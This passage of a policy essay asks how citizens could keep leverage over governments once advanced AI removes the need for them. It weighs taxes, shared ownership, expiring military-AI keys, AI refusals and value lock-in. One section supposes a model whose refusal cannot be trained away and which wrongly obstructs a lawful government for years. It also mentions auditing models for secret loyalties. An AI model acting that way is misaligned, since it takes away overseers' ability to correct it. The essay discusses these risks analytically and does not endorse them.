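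Powell's version covers conflicts with no fixed end. If both sides care enough about the future and a fight would destroy a fifth of the income, a side gains by fighting early when waiting would suddenly cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to states that see a rival approaching superintelligence, and finds a significant risk that they would attack first.

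Citizens are less likely to do so. They disagree about how much power they will lose, and few people would join a revolt because of a forecast. They may also lose their power in steps too small to fight over. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over land that makes its holder stronger. If each piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side can take the land bit by bit, never taking more than the other will accept, and they never fight. They go to war only over something like a mountain pass, which would change the odds suddenly.

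As with land, control of one police force, ministry or power station makes it easier to get control of the next. A leader who automated them one at a time and kept people comfortable might never give the public a good enough reason to resist. But resisting early is also risky. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. This led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides wanted to avoid.

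In a democracy, people can at least try to protect themselves by passing laws. Such laws secure their position only if they would still work once citizens had nothing left to threaten with.

### Taxes and shared ownership

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax" on the use of AI. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government $0.10. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, and smaller AI companies would be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so Argentina could raise revenue from a model running in the United States.

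Irwin and colleagues want such taxes passed while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The timing is right, but the tax would be hard to collect. Only the AI company sees everything its model does, so it could under-report its tokens or leave out the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check the numbers, and that the government should charge a standard rate for each type of model if the checks fail. Neither method works reliably yet, so inspectors would need access to the model's inner workings. A business that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would be even harder to tax.

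Other governments might also object. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues think only a coalition of countries could resist such pressure.

A token tax would also need a high rate, or enormous spending on AI, to raise enough money. In the earlier example of a rich country where wages had halved as a share of income, the government was short by 4.4 per cent of GDP. A 10 per cent tax would fill that gap only if consumers spent 44 per cent of GDP on tokens.

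Even a tax that raised enough money would fail the test, because it would make the government a kind of rentier state, dependent on a few AI companies for revenue. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, though they are wrong that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. The government would still want consumers to have money, since it taxes their spending, but if that money came from welfare payments, the tax would recover at most a tenth of it.

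Irwin and colleagues also mention sovereign wealth funds for AI, which would give the public a share of the profits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by half, to about $1,000. The state's supreme court ruled that he could, because legislators must approve the dividend like any other spending. Alaskans can vote out politicians who cut it too much, but people who had lost that power would have to rely on the government's goodwill.

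If everyone were given shares of their own, they could lose those too. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen and managers controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this only as long as the government enforced it.

Ownership would do better on the test if owners also controlled the machines. If cities, unions and pension funds each ran data centres that the economy needed, they could threaten to switch them off. Like the citizens in the last row of the table, they would keep some power for later. This arrangement would probably be less efficient than running a few enormous data centres, and it would fail if the government's robots could seize the buildings.

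### Limits on governments and companies

Laws could restrict what governments and companies do with AI, but they might stop working without anyone repealing them. Rose Hadshar, who worked on Forethought's research into AI-enabled coups, described how this could happen in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. She doesn't expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote, but she imagines political parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems from big technology companies. In this scenario, nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best state payments, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Most people go along with it because they are getting richer.

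Hadshar would give legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to AI as good as the government's. She also wants companies to be more open about what their systems can do and what deals they make with governments, and she would spread computing power more widely. Auditors could check models for secret loyalties. She warns, though, that measures against one kind of power grab may make it easier for somebody else to take power.

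These measures would help people notice what was happening while they could still respond, but they do less well on the test. Even if an excellent AI adviser helped a court quickly establish that an order was illegal, the court would still need someone to enforce its ruling.

An older method is to make a ruler's powers expire. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 prohibited a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. After that, officers' legal authority to punish mutiny and desertion expired after a short period, usually a year, unless Parliament renewed it, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would lose that authority. A modern legislature could require military AI to stop working unless the legislature renewed a digital key each year. The shutdown would be automatic, so citizens wouldn't have to threaten anyone.

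The lock would have to be one the government couldn't remove. Around 1960, the American Thor missiles stationed in England needed a British and an American officer to turn separate keys. This worked because two governments controlled the keys, and each had its own reasons to refuse. A legislature whose members owed their careers to the president would be a much weaker second keyholder.

The same reasoning applies to who develops AI. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill are wary of putting all advanced AI into one international project. They prefer an international body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, that would hire several competing developers.

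### AI that refuses to help

Developers could build the protection into the AI itself. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

This comes closest to passing the test, because the machines' refusal wouldn't depend on what citizens could threaten.

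But the refusal lasts only as long as the people who control the training want it to. Anthropic can rewrite the document, and says that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A government could also use another company's models, train its own, or remove the refusals from an open-weight model with a little training.

A refusal that nobody could train away would be more reliable, but it would also prevent developers from correcting a model that refused by mistake. A model that mistook a lawful election for a seizure of power, for example, might obstruct the new government for years. Many safety researchers want people to be able to correct and shut down AI systems because nobody yet knows how to give those systems the right values.

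One compromise would let a developer change these rules only if several independent outsiders agreed and could inspect the training. This would make secret changes harder while still allowing people to fix mistakes. As with the digital key, though, it would work only if the outsiders stayed independent of both the company and the government.

### Technologies that spread power

Some technologists want to speed up inventions that make people harder to control. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

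Encryption is the best example. A phone can instantly encrypt a message that a supercomputer might need longer than a human lifetime to break. Similar methods could let people use powerful AI in someone else's data centre without revealing their questions. Solar panels and batteries make it harder to cut off a household's electricity. Better ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet light and fast vaccine production would protect people from engineered diseases, removing one of the strongest arguments for giving governments emergency powers.

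Encryption protects people less well against force. A government that can't break the encryption can still threaten someone until they hand over the password, or pressure the company that provides the service. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.

Self-sufficiency also makes people independent without making anyone need them. In early democracies, the ability to leave gave people a say because the ruler wanted their taxes. A family with solar panels and their own AI might live well without the government's help, but a government that didn't need their taxes would lose nothing by ignoring them. Their independence would pass the test only if the government also had no use for their land or electricity.

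For this reason, some people think the weak are safe only if they can hurt the strong. Weapons that every citizen could use might give rulers a reason to be careful, but they would also bring back the danger Bostrom describes, that a few violent people could do enormous harm.

It is also unclear how far anyone can steer the technology. Solar panels were once so expensive that satellites were among their few uses. Subsidies and early customers helped producers make more panels, which lowered prices and helped the panels spread around the world. Early support for private or decentralised AI might work similarly. But much of AI's progress has come from more computing power and data, which favours large organisations, and military competition pushes governments towards the most powerful AI.

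### What existed by late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

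Companies have abandoned promises like this before. In 2018 Google said it would not design AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed that promise from its principles.

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

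| | Can a court enforce it? | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Companies can leave without a penalty |
| California's law | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government |
| European Union's AI Act | Yes, with large fines for companies | It exempts military, defence and national security uses |
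| Anthropic's rules for Claude | No | The company can change them |

The European Union's AI Act is the law most relevant to a government's power over its own people. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places. But its exemption for national security covers many of the uses that would matter most to a government trying to stay in power.

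The binding laws mainly address accidents and misuse by private groups, and hardly cover what a government may do with obedient AI. They also depend on legislatures and courts that can still make people comply. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so even the existing protections had a powerful opponent. None of these measures would do much for citizens who had lost their bargaining power, except perhaps Anthropic's rules, which would depend on Anthropic continuing to follow them.

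### Could a political order become permanent?

The contingency claim implies that every political order is temporary, because the conditions behind it keep changing. Even a bad order after AI would eventually end. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues instead that once AI can do everything a person can, at least as well and as cheaply, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

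Past regimes have ended because rulers died, foreigners intervened, or technology and society changed. AI officials wouldn't die of old age, and computers could copy their instructions without errors and store them in many places. The institution could also keep unused copies of its original AI systems and start one up whenever a new dilemma arose, to ask what the original values required.

If individual systems changed their values at random, a majority vote would usually correct the error. If five AI judges each had an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding wrongly, a majority would decide wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the three researchers suggest giving them slightly different backgrounds. An institution that was still worried could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, including much of philosophy.

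All this would protect the institution only from internal changes. For outside threats, *AGI and Lock-in* assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then run enough loyal AI to watch anyone who might build a rival or a weapon of mass destruction.

That assumption leaves out most of politics. In late 2026 the United States and China couldn't settle a dispute about chips. To create such an institution, they would have to agree on values for all time and give up any means of changing their minds. Factions within each government would also argue over the wording. The three researchers reply that they claim only that the institution is feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would want one. The objection is also weaker if one group has already taken power, because that group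 wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

Permanence might not require a single ruler, although Riedel's definition of lock-in, as reported in *What is lock-in*, involves one agency at the top of the world order whose values never change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if people settle other star systems, and each system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds each one at the start could keep it indefinitely. This would be a balance of power, since no holder could conquer the others, but people living under a bad ruler could expect no help from outside.

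Such stability could also protect good institutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that liberal democracy may need some of this stability to survive in the long run. Citizens who expect to lose their bargaining power have a reason to want democratic rules that no later ruler can change.

But people are poor judges of which rules deserve to last. The American constitution prohibited any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. It also guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state agrees to give that up, and this guarantee has no end date. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming and the same number of senators. If machines had enforced the rules of 1789 exactly and forever, most Americans might never have gained the vote.

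An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule, but it could make a good one useless. Suppose voters in 2030 secured a right to a share of AI profits for twenty years. In 2050 they would have to ask for it again, perhaps from people who no longer needed anything from them. As long as votes were counted honestly, it would be safer to let the government's powers over AI expire unless voters renewed them, and to keep the people's rights in force unless voters chose to change them.
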